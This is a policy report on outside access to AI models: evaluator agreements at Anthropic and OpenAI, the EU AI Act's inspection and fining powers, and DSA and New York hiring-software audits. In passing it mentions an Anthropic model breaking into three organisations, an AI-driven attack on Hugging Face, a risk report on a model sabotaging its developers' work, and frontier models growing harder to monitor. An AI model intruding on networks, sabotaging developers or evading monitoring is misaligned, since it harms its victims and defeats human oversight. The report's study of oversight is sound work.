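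*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents METR's first results from inside Anthropic, on how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Evidence on this question matters for safety, because very fast progress could leave people too little time to notice problems, but it would also help competitors. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, while Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said it was removing information that could accelerate other developers.

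Anthropic did not suppress disagreement. On the same day, METR published its verdict on the models Anthropic had in July, based on its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers who can't see the evidence must take such conclusions largely on trust. This is a bigger problem here than it would be with a simple measurement because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have read it differently.

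The forum's conditions might not have changed this outcome much. They allow redactions that protect critical intellectual property, which is roughly the reason Anthropic gave. But they require a time limit on the redaction process, so a company could not use it to delay publication indefinitely.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has more detailed rules. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. A separate rule covers what employees say in conversation. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the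 conclusions. The rule helps prevent Apollo from publishing a misunderstanding, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report when Apollo has no other evidence for it.

One partial remedy is to let an outsider compare the public version of a document with the original. METR (2026) did this in March 2026 for Anthropic's report on the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging its developers' work. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, and METR assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. The public still couldn't read the redacted passages, but METR had judged whether Anthropic had good reason to withhold them.

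### Depending on the company's goodwill

Evaluators may hold back even if the company never asks them to. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They say such considerations "impacted judgment calls" as they drafted, edited and negotiated redactions, but they stand by their claims and conclusions.

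Because of this admission, readers should give less weight to the report's emphasis and tone than to its specific factual claims, which the investigators defend without qualification. The admission doesn't show that any finding is false. The investigators also had a defensible reason to protect future access, since the public learns less if no company lets investigators in again. An evaluator with a guaranteed right to return could write a frank report without risking its next visit.

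Evaluators risk losing access to companies' models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from the two companies. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. A non-profit organisation has reason to be careful if a state institute with years of experience can lose access.

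The forum's letter calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. Neither measure would force a company to invite an evaluator back. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions. A company could still go ahead with a model that an evaluator had advised against, even if the evaluator had excellent access and complete freedom to publish.

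### Who checks the evaluators

There are few evaluation organisations to choose from. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its team at Anthropic has only six people. A ban on working for several competing companies would protect secrets but make this shortage worse. METR would have to choose one of the two, could no longer compare them, and would depend more heavily on the one it chose.

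Bringing in new firms raises the question of who is competent. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes.

Other industries usually address this through accreditation. A recognised body confirms that a firm is competent to carry out a certain kind of audit, and clients or regulators accept audits only from accredited firms. In its 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the UK government starts with individual professionals. It plans a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later support a scheme for certifying or registering them. It also set aside £11 million to develop new assurance methods.

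An accrediting body needs agreed methods to test firms against. It could already check whether a firm keeps data secure, discloses its funding or meets AEF-1. Judging whether a firm can find a model's hidden goals would be harder, because experts still disagree about which methods work. Strict requirements now might exclude the small research groups developing those methods and favour large consulting firms, which have more experience with paperwork.

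Accreditation is also weak evidence of how well a firm performed on a particular job. The proposed "auditor of auditors" would address this by inspecting auditors' work. Financial auditing in the United States has had such a body since 2002, when Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. The board registers audit firms, inspects samples of their audits and can fine them.

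For AI, such a body could read the evidence that the public can't. For example, it could examine the material redacted from METR's assessment of Anthropic and report whether it supports the conclusions and whether each redaction had a legitimate purpose. It could also ask evaluators whether a company had pressed them to soften their findings. To do this, it would need a legal right to the unredacted files, staff who can understand them, and funding that AI companies don't control. Otherwise it would depend on the companies' goodwill as much as the evaluators do.

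## What the European Commission can demand from AI developers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the legal power to question developers of general-purpose AI models, demand access to the models and fine companies that refuse. It doesn't need the company's consent, whereas an evaluator who works by invitation can see only what the company agrees to show. The powers cover every company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

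The AI Office, a department of the Commission, does most of the work. The heaviest duties apply to models "with systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations belongs in this category. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

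### Four powers

| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and other information | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and request access to it | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Request changes or safeguards, or have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | When necessary and appropriate |
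| 101 | Impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | When a provider breaks the rules or refuses a request, intentionally or through negligence |

Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, a request for information from the European Commission must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for their answers.

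Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can evaluate a model for compliance only if it has already asked for information and found it insufficient. It can investigate a systemic risk without that step, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission's AI Office. In both cases, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but doesn't need its approval.

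Before asking for information, access or changes, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about matters such as its internal tests and safeguards. The Act leaves this choice to the AI Office, so a company can't insist on a dialogue to gain time. If the company offers during the dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, *Article 93* of the Act lets the Commission make the offer binding and take no further action.

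Under Article 93, the Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The clause on restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model doesn't mention an evaluation. Read literally, it could allow the Commission to ask a company to withdraw a model the Commission has never evaluated, although a court would probably want strong reasons for such a drastic step.

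Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine an AI developer that ignores a request to provide information, give access or take measures. The maximum fine is €15 million for companies with a turnover of up to €500 million and 3% of turnover for larger companies, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

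### What access can include

The rules for carrying out an evaluation are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August. Access may include:

- APIs and the company's internal access
- source code and model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it

The Commission can ask for all the access that the company's own employees have, and the Regulation does not limit it to that. In principle, this is more access than any company had voluntarily given outside evaluators by January 2026. However, the access must be appropriate to the aim of the evaluation. For example, the Commission would struggle to justify asking for a model's weights to find out whether a chatbot refuses dangerous questions.

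The decision requesting access must set a time limit and specify the tools, components and conditions. It may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (how long the model takes to reply) and throughput (how much work it handles in a given time). These figures can determine whether an evaluation is feasible. An agent that calls the model 200 times in sequence during a task spends 10 minutes waiting if each reply takes 3 seconds, but 100 minutes if each takes 30 seconds. Even if the decision contains no figures, the company must not impose technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation.

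To keep its test questions secret, the Commission may also require the company to disable any logging that could record what the evaluators do. The Regulation includes no method for confirming that the logging is off. If the tests run on the company's own servers, officials would have to trust the company or use something like the secure enclaves in the double-blind pilots. With logging off, the evaluators would also hold the only record of the tests, which could matter if the company later disputes the results.

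#### Who carries out the tests

The Commission can do the testing itself or appoint independent experts. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list based on such a call, through EU procurement or directly from the scientific panel. When it judges their independence, it must consider earlier appointments by the Commission, contracts with any model provider over at least the previous 12 months, and shared ownership, management, staff and resources. Each expert must declare their interests.

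A recent contract with an AI developer counts against an expert but does not rule them out. The evaluators who know frontier models best, such as METR and Apollo Research, have recent agreements with those models' developers. A strict reading of this rule would exclude much of the available expertise, while a lenient one would let a contractor examine a company for the regulator months after working for it.

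#### Who decides what is confidential

Experts must keep what they see confidential, and the Commission must assess their information security before it appoints them. Once the Commission opens proceedings that could lead to a fine, it can require a company to mark its business secrets, justify each claim and supply a redacted version with a short description of every redaction. If the company doesn't do this, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim, the company has a week to object. The Commission can then decide to disclose the information, but must wait at least another week before doing so.

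METR's contracts let AI companies redact its reports, but under the Regulation, the Commission decides which secrets are genuine. The public may still not get a fuller account, because the Regulation doesn't require anyone to publish the results of an evaluation.

#### Changes from the draft

The final text is somewhat more favorable to companies than the draft described in dig.watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. Companies now have at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings, up from 14. The draft would have let the Commission order a company to "disable and remove" logging measures, but the final text only lets it order the company to disable them. A company can therefore keep its logging software in place and switch it on again after the evaluation.

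Other changes favour the Commission. The draft required access "in a timely and effective manner", while the final text requires it "without undue delay" and within the deadline set in the decision. The Commission may have added the power to require minimum performance, latency or throughput after the consultation, since dig.watch's summary of the draft does not mention it. The final text keeps the list of possible forms of access, including weights and source code.

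### An imagined evaluation

Suppose a developer's answers to an information request leave it unclear whether its newest model can break into company networks. On 1 March 2027, after consulting the AI Board, the Commission adopts a decision requesting access by 15 March. It asks to be able to send the model at least 10,000 queries a day, with and without its safeguards, and to examine the weights on the developer's servers.

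The developer first asks for another month to prepare a secure connection. It must give its reasons before the deadline expires, and the Commission must consider whether they are well supported and whether an extension would harm the investigation. A one-week extension might be reasonable, since rushing to provide access to the weights could create a security vulnerability.

Next, the developer objects to one of the experts, who used to advise a competitor. The Regulation entitles the developer to submit observations but doesn't require the evaluation to stop in the meantime. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that they do not meet the criteria.

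The developer could also challenge the decision in court. Under general EU law, this does not suspend a decision unless the court orders it.

On 22 March, the evaluators get access, but the developer has kept them on an ordinary customer's limit of 1,000 queries a day. Their planned 30,000 queries would take 30 days instead of three. Because the decision specified the rate, the Commission can easily show that the developer has not complied and can start proceedings towards a fine. If the decision had not specified a rate, the two sides might have spent weeks arguing about whether the limit materially impedes the evaluation.

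The developer could also connect the evaluators to a version of the model with weaker hacking skills. The Regulation doesn't prescribe a way to detect this, but the Commission can ask for access to the hosting infrastructure and could make attestation a condition of the evaluation.

Suppose that the developer lifts the limit and the evaluators finish on 30 April. They conclude that the model can break into ordinary company networks and that its safeguards are easy to get around. The Commission now has two routes, which it can combine:

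- It can request better safeguards under Article 93. For this, it doesn't have to prove that the developer broke any rule, only that the evaluation raised a serious and substantiated concern.
- It can seek a fine if the developer should have found the problem in its own tests. It would then send the developer its preliminary findings, say on 18 May, and wait until at least 8 June for a reply of up to 50 pages. The developer's outside lawyers and experts could examine the Commission's evidence, normally without redactions, but could not share confidential parts with their client.

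In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, even before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety, and evidence that on first examination points to an infringement. A dangerous model whose developer has followed all the rules would not meet the second condition.

This example optimistically assumes about 14 weeks from the decision to the developer's reply. The Regulation sets a minimum time for the reply but no maximum for any stage. By June, the developer might already have replaced the model, so a finding could come too late to protect users of the old one. The Commission could still fine the developer, because it has five years to impose a fine. Each new step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time in court.

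If the developer refuses access, the Commission can fine it and ultimately request that it withdraw the model from the EU. Articles 91 to 93 don't provide for searches of a company's offices, which the Commission can carry out in competition cases. It is unclear whether the Commission could charge the developer for each further day of refusal. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" when it explains how to set the amount, but it grants only the power to impose fines.

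### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mätzler writes that supervision had been very cooperative until then. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their special duties.

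The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders and how they monitor models after release. Virkkunen did not name the recipients but confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules.

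The question about outside evaluators gives voluntary arrangements some legal weight, because a company risks a fine if it misleads the Commission by claiming to give an evaluator employee-like access. The Commission could also compare the companies' answers and ask why one of them allows much less access than the others.

The requests were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can be fined for giving a false answer to a simple request, but not for leaving it unanswered. Article 101 of the AI Act makes no such distinction, and Stan reports that refusing a request is enough for a fine. According to Euractiv, however, the Commission sends a second request if the first goes unanswered, and the company risks a fine only if it ignores both.

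The Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the attack on Hugging Face and another incident that summer, in which an Anthropic model broke into three organisations. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the requests on 9 October. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had found the documents the companies shared voluntarily insufficient.

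In November, the Commission asked the two companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

By 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced an Article 92 evaluation of any model. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying it had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies and was assessing their replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January. The Commission can open proceedings without first evaluating a model, so the first case under these rules may rely on documents alone, which would leave the provisions on weights, latency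 and logging untested.

### National authorities and finished products

The Commission's powers under Articles 91 to 93 apply to models. National market surveillance authorities are responsible for most high-risk products built on those models, such as the CV-sorting agent from the earlier example. They can inspect the provider's documentation and, as the law firm CMS notes, the data used to train, validate and test the system. They can also exercise their powers remotely, according to the European Commission's *Article 74*.

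Source code is harder for authorities to get. An authority must make a reasoned request and meet two conditions in the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The code must be necessary to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, and the authority must have exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. The rules are looser when the Commission evaluates a general-purpose model, because it can ask for source code at the start if that suits the aim of the evaluation.

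The national power will have little practical use before December 2027, because the requirements that the code would help check don't apply until then. Many member states are also behind schedule. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight had told the Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

A national authority may also need information about a model made by another company. If the CV-sorting agent rejects older applicants because of how the underlying model behaves, the agent's provider may not be able to explain it. Under the version of Article 75 that Mishcon de Reya reproduces, which predates the July amendment, an authority that had made all appropriate efforts to obtain information about the model could ask the AI Office for it. The office then had to supply whatever it considered relevant within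 30 days.

The July amendments in the Digital Omnibus moved supervision of some products from national authorities to the AI Office. The office now has sole responsibility for systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. For example, if OpenAI sold a CV-sorting agent based on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, but a national authority would supervise a start-up's agent built on the same model.

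The procedure for these new cases is not final. The Commission has drafted a separate regulation for the AI Office's proceedings on AI systems, which, like Regulation 2026/1755, covers access to the file and limitation periods. In its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, from November 2026, the Future of Life Institute broadly supports these parts. It also asks for equal treatment of the parties on time limits and stronger protection of third parties who give the Commission information. This protection matters for access because a whistleblower or a small business customer may be the only outsider who knows which records to ask for.

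### Objections and replies

The main legal objection to the current investigations is that the AI Act may not cover them. The Act exempts research, and both of the summer's incidents happened during tests. In *'AI must remain under human direction'*, Constantin (2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. If it does not, the Commission's powers would be weakest for the models that outsiders know least about, such as the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

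People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 of the Act partly supports this view, because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that may arise from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. But that duty applies only to models within the Act's scope, and a court might decide that the Act doesn't cover a model that never reached the market. The first formal case could settle this question.

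Companies also have a practical reason to worry about such broad access, since anyone who wants to steal a frontier model could target the Commission and its experts. The Regulation requires security checks on experts and limits access to what the evaluation needs, but it sets no rule on where the weights must stay. The Commission could reduce the risk by examining the weights on the company's own servers, though it would then depend more on the company's equipment.

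Other critics think the Commission is too passive. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The AI Office has since opened channels through which it may learn of future incidents from public complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other companies' models.

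In an open letter that Uuk summarises, the think tanks The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain called on the Commission to use all its powers, from evaluating models to fining companies and removing models from the market. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. Virkkunen has said the Commission stands ready to take "all necessary steps". The Commission's caution is partly due to the law, which lets it evaluate a model to check compliance only after it has found the company's answers insufficient. It could evaluate a model for systemic risk without that step, but by early December it had not announced such an evaluation.

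The letter's signatories also object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies say about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power, test results and similar matters. The Commission has the legal power to do this, because it can demand access to a company's infrastructure and repeat its tests, but its staff is limited. Apollo Research's work at OpenAI takes six people four months. If each evaluation needed as much effort, the 36 people whom Stan counted in the evaluation unit could complete 18 a year if they did no other work. Outside experts could increase that number if the Commission finds enough who are competent and independent.

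## Audits required by law: online platforms and hiring software

A regulator with few staff can cover more companies if the law requires each company to commission an independent audit. Since 2023, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required such audits of the largest online platforms, and New York City has required them of employers that screen job applicants with software. Enough results are now public to judge whether auditors get usable and timely access, whether they choose what to examine, and whether their findings have consequences.

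### What the Digital Services Act requires

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and publishes the list. Article 37 requires the company behind each designated service to commission and pay for an audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act. Some duties are narrow, such as offering a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. Others are very broad, above all the duty in Articles 34 and 35 to assess and reduce "systemic risks", for example to children or elections.

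On paper, these auditors have better access than most evaluators who test AI models by invitation. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436*, they can ask at any time for any information they need, including personal data. The company should give them access to its algorithms, test environments and premises, and provide staff to explain how everything works. It must not influence their choice of methods. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act also excludes auditors who have recently sold the company related services and bans fees that depend on the result.

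For each duty, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", with high but not absolute confidence. The auditor then gives an overall opinion, which is normally negative if any conclusion is negative. The report must also include a declaration of interests, the methods and a list of outsiders consulted, according to the text of the Act in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. If the opinion isn't positive, the auditor recommends specific fixes. The company then has a month to adopt an implementation report, which explains how it will make them or why it won't. The company must eventually publish both reports.

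### Results of the published audits

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG itself audits platforms under the DSA, so it has an interest in showing that the audits lead to improvement.

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 16 | 19 |
| Another opinion, or none | 3 | 4 |
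| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG earlier counted 18 negative opinions out of 19 in 2024. Either way, most services failed overall because of a small number of duties. In 2025, companies did worst on the duty to tell people promptly what had happened to their reports of illegal content and how to contest the decision. Auditors gave a negative conclusion on this duty in 43% of audit reports.

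The fall in negative conclusions from 11% to 6% may overstate the improvement. The three percentages for each year add up to 100, so they leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. If an auditor finds a breach one year and declines to judge the same duty the next, the figures improve even if the company has changed nothing. Missing conclusions were most common at Zalando, Facebook and Instagram.

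Companies had published only part of the third round of Digital Services Act reports by 1 December 2026, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). In that round, FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had again refused to introduce age verification across its site.

The audit duty will soon cover ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until the end of December to meet the extra duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. The first audit report could take much longer. Temu, an online marketplace designated in May 2024, had still not published an audit by December 2025.

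### How the auditors worked

The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (Albert, 2025, *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*). They used a standard derived from financial auditing, under which auditors mainly inspect documents, interview staff and check that procedures exist. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond the Checkbox* that this approach suits accounting controls, which rarely change by themselves, better than recommendation algorithms that are continually retrained.

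Solarova and colleagues compared how the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok assessed the same duties. Under one duty, platforms must not show ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. EY reached positive conclusions for YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. It reported that YouTube distinguished minors from adults with reasonable accuracy, but gave no accuracy figure and did not explain how it had checked. For Facebook and Instagram, it accepted the ages users had entered.

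KPMG was more open about the gaps in its TikTok audit. It said it lacked the evidence to tell whether users' settings had changed their recommendations throughout the audit period, and it reached a negative conclusion. If this pattern is common, auditors can protect their clients by saying less about the limits of their work. But the comparison covers only four reports, and the confidential versions may describe the methods in more detail.

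The auditors also avoided interpreting the law. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that EY's contract with Meta excluded legal interpretation and left Meta to define ambiguous terms. For example, the Act requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" manner, which Meta defined as 72 hours. EY never said whether any of Meta's definitions was adequate.

Holznagel argues that an auditor who accepts the company's reading of the law is no longer checking compliance with the law. The Delegated Regulation contributes to this problem because its preamble bases the audit criteria on the company's own benchmarks. If the company meets a benchmark that the auditor thinks is too lax, the auditor is still supposed to conclude "positive with comments".

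The three accounting firms also stated that they gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of the platforms' algorithms. They did little practical testing either. Facebook offers a feed without profiling, but campaigners had pointed out that the setting doesn't stay on. EY didn't mention the problem, which anyone with an account could have checked. Zornetta (2026), who studied all 19 reports from the first round, also found significant problems in how auditors verified platforms' transparency.

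### Duties under investigation

The most serious gaps concern duties that the Commission is already investigating. In its first audit of Facebook, EY reached no conclusion on 14 provisions because of such investigations, including the main duties on systemic risk. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG advises auditors to do this, because the Commission may hold important evidence that they haven't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip these duties.

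FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, judged the duties under investigation anyway. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithms, advertising and use of data contributed to systemic risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the data risks but never produced it. X then refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the Commission's investigation, and hired a new auditor, BDO. BDO belongs to the same industry group and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

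As a result, X's second audit contained no negative conclusion on any single duty, but BDO gave a negative overall opinion because so many investigations were open. Soon afterwards, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, following an investigation it had opened in 2023.

In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the European Commission criticises Meta's handling of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission thinks that Meta never properly assessed this risk and that the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments. EY had given no conclusion on these duties in 2024, so its audit gave the public no warning. The Commission's finding isn't final, though, and an auditor who checked only Meta's procedures might also have missed the problem.

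The audits had bigger weaknesses than access. EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully and imposed no limits. The results were slow to appear. Companies published the first audits in November 2024, for a period that began in August 2023. Auditors could choose what to examine but made little use of that freedom. A company can reject the auditor's recommendations and replace the auditor. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but it has to build its own case first.

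### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, classifies or recommends job candidates and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Since July 2023, an employer may not use such a tool in the city unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor must not have helped to build, sell or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor apart from the audit fee.

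The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women for interviews. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67. If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

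American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so 0.67 would be a warning. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The employer can publish the ratio and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might use the ratio as evidence in a lawsuit under other laws.

The ratio can also mislead:

- **Small samples.** If the tool selects 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women, the ratio is again 0.67. Selecting one more woman would raise it to 0.83.
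- **Pooled data.** The city's rules allow an audit to combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose ten employers each have 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. Nine select 30% of both, and the tenth selects 30% of men and 20% of women. The combined ratio is 0.97, which hides the problem at the tenth.
- **Missing groups.** The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability. A recruitment agent that rejects older applicants could get a perfect result.

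### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance* (2024), a team led by Lucas Wright of Cornell University checked how many employers publish the documents Local Law 144 requires. For the study, 155 students searched for the documents of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices about the use of a tool.

These numbers don't measure how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may not use such software at all. It may have decided that its recruiters rely on the software too little for the law to apply, or it may have hidden the report where the students didn't find it. If half of the 391 employers used a covered tool, the 18 reports would mean that about 9% of those employers complied. If only one in 20 used one, the figure would be about 92%.

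Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been mostly fair by this measure, but employers with worse results may also have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has the same difficulty. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to a summary on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department struggled to identify violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit.

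The department's own checks were also poor. It had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Some of these may be lawful, but employers' secrecy alone cannot explain such a large difference. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints. The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

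New York's scheme does worse than the DSA on all three parts of the test. The auditor usually receives figures on past applicants, which are enough to calculate the ratio but not to find out why it is low. The law fixes the main calculation, and the employer decides whether to have an audit. A bad result has no automatic consequence. The fine for failing to comply is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, though each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

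### How the design of the duty affects the results

| | Digital Services Act | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the law applies | The Commission, based on user numbers | The employer, unless the city objects |
| Who picks the auditor | The platform | The employer or the tool's vendor |
| What the auditor can see | Data, algorithms, staff and premises | Usually past outcomes for each group |
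| Who checks the audit | The Commission, with no routine inspection of auditors' work | A city department that has acted mainly on complaints |

The clearest difference comes from who decides whether the law applies. In 2025, 23 of the 25 services with an audit duty published a report, and anyone could see from the Commission's list that Temu and XNXX had not. New York has no such list. It could create one by requiring every large employer to declare each year which hiring tools it uses, if any. An inspector could then compare these declarations with the vendors' customer records.

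More access has not led to more informative audits. The DSA's auditors could examine the algorithms but gave no assurance on them, while a New York auditor with only a table of outcomes can calculate an easily understood ratio. New York's rules define the measure, so employers can't substitute their own idea of fairness, but auditors have no duty to look for problems outside the formula. The DSA covers far more kinds of harm but lets companies decide much of what counts as success.

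Both laws let the company choose its auditor, and neither provides for anyone to repeat the auditor's work regularly, so a lenient auditor is unlikely to be exposed. X's change of auditor attracted attention only because FTI's critical report was already public.

### Should the audited company pay?

Supporters of company-paid audits point to financial auditing, in which companies pay the firms that check their accounts and investors still rely on the results. In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) use this model to propose mandatory AI audits by professional auditors who follow set standards under government oversight. Under such a system, the companies that create the risk pay for the audits, and many audit firms can work at once, whereas the Commission would struggle to audit 25 large services a year with its own staff.

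The DSA audits also show that auditors can criticise the companies that pay them. In 2025, 19 of 23 services received a negative overall opinion from an auditor they had hired. FTI criticised both X and Pornhub while working for them.

Critics reply that financial auditing depends on safeguards that these schemes lack. For example, accounting standards define revenue, so a company can't invent its own definition. Investors who lose money may be able to sue, and public bodies inspect the auditors. Financial audits still sometimes fail. Albert reports that the UK regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in November 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years, in a case unrelated to X. Financial auditing had a regulator to catch this. The Commission can request information from DSA auditors, but no comparable body routinely inspects their files.

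The company's power to replace its auditor may matter more than the fee. X would have had less to gain from rejecting FTI's findings if FTI had been certain to return the next year. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms that prevent AI companies from shopping for favourable auditors, along with waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. Some EU audit rules, however, require companies to change auditors at regular intervals to protect independence. A fixed term of several years would allow for such changes while stopping a company from dismissing an auditor after one bad report. The regulator could permit an earlier change if the auditor's work was poor.

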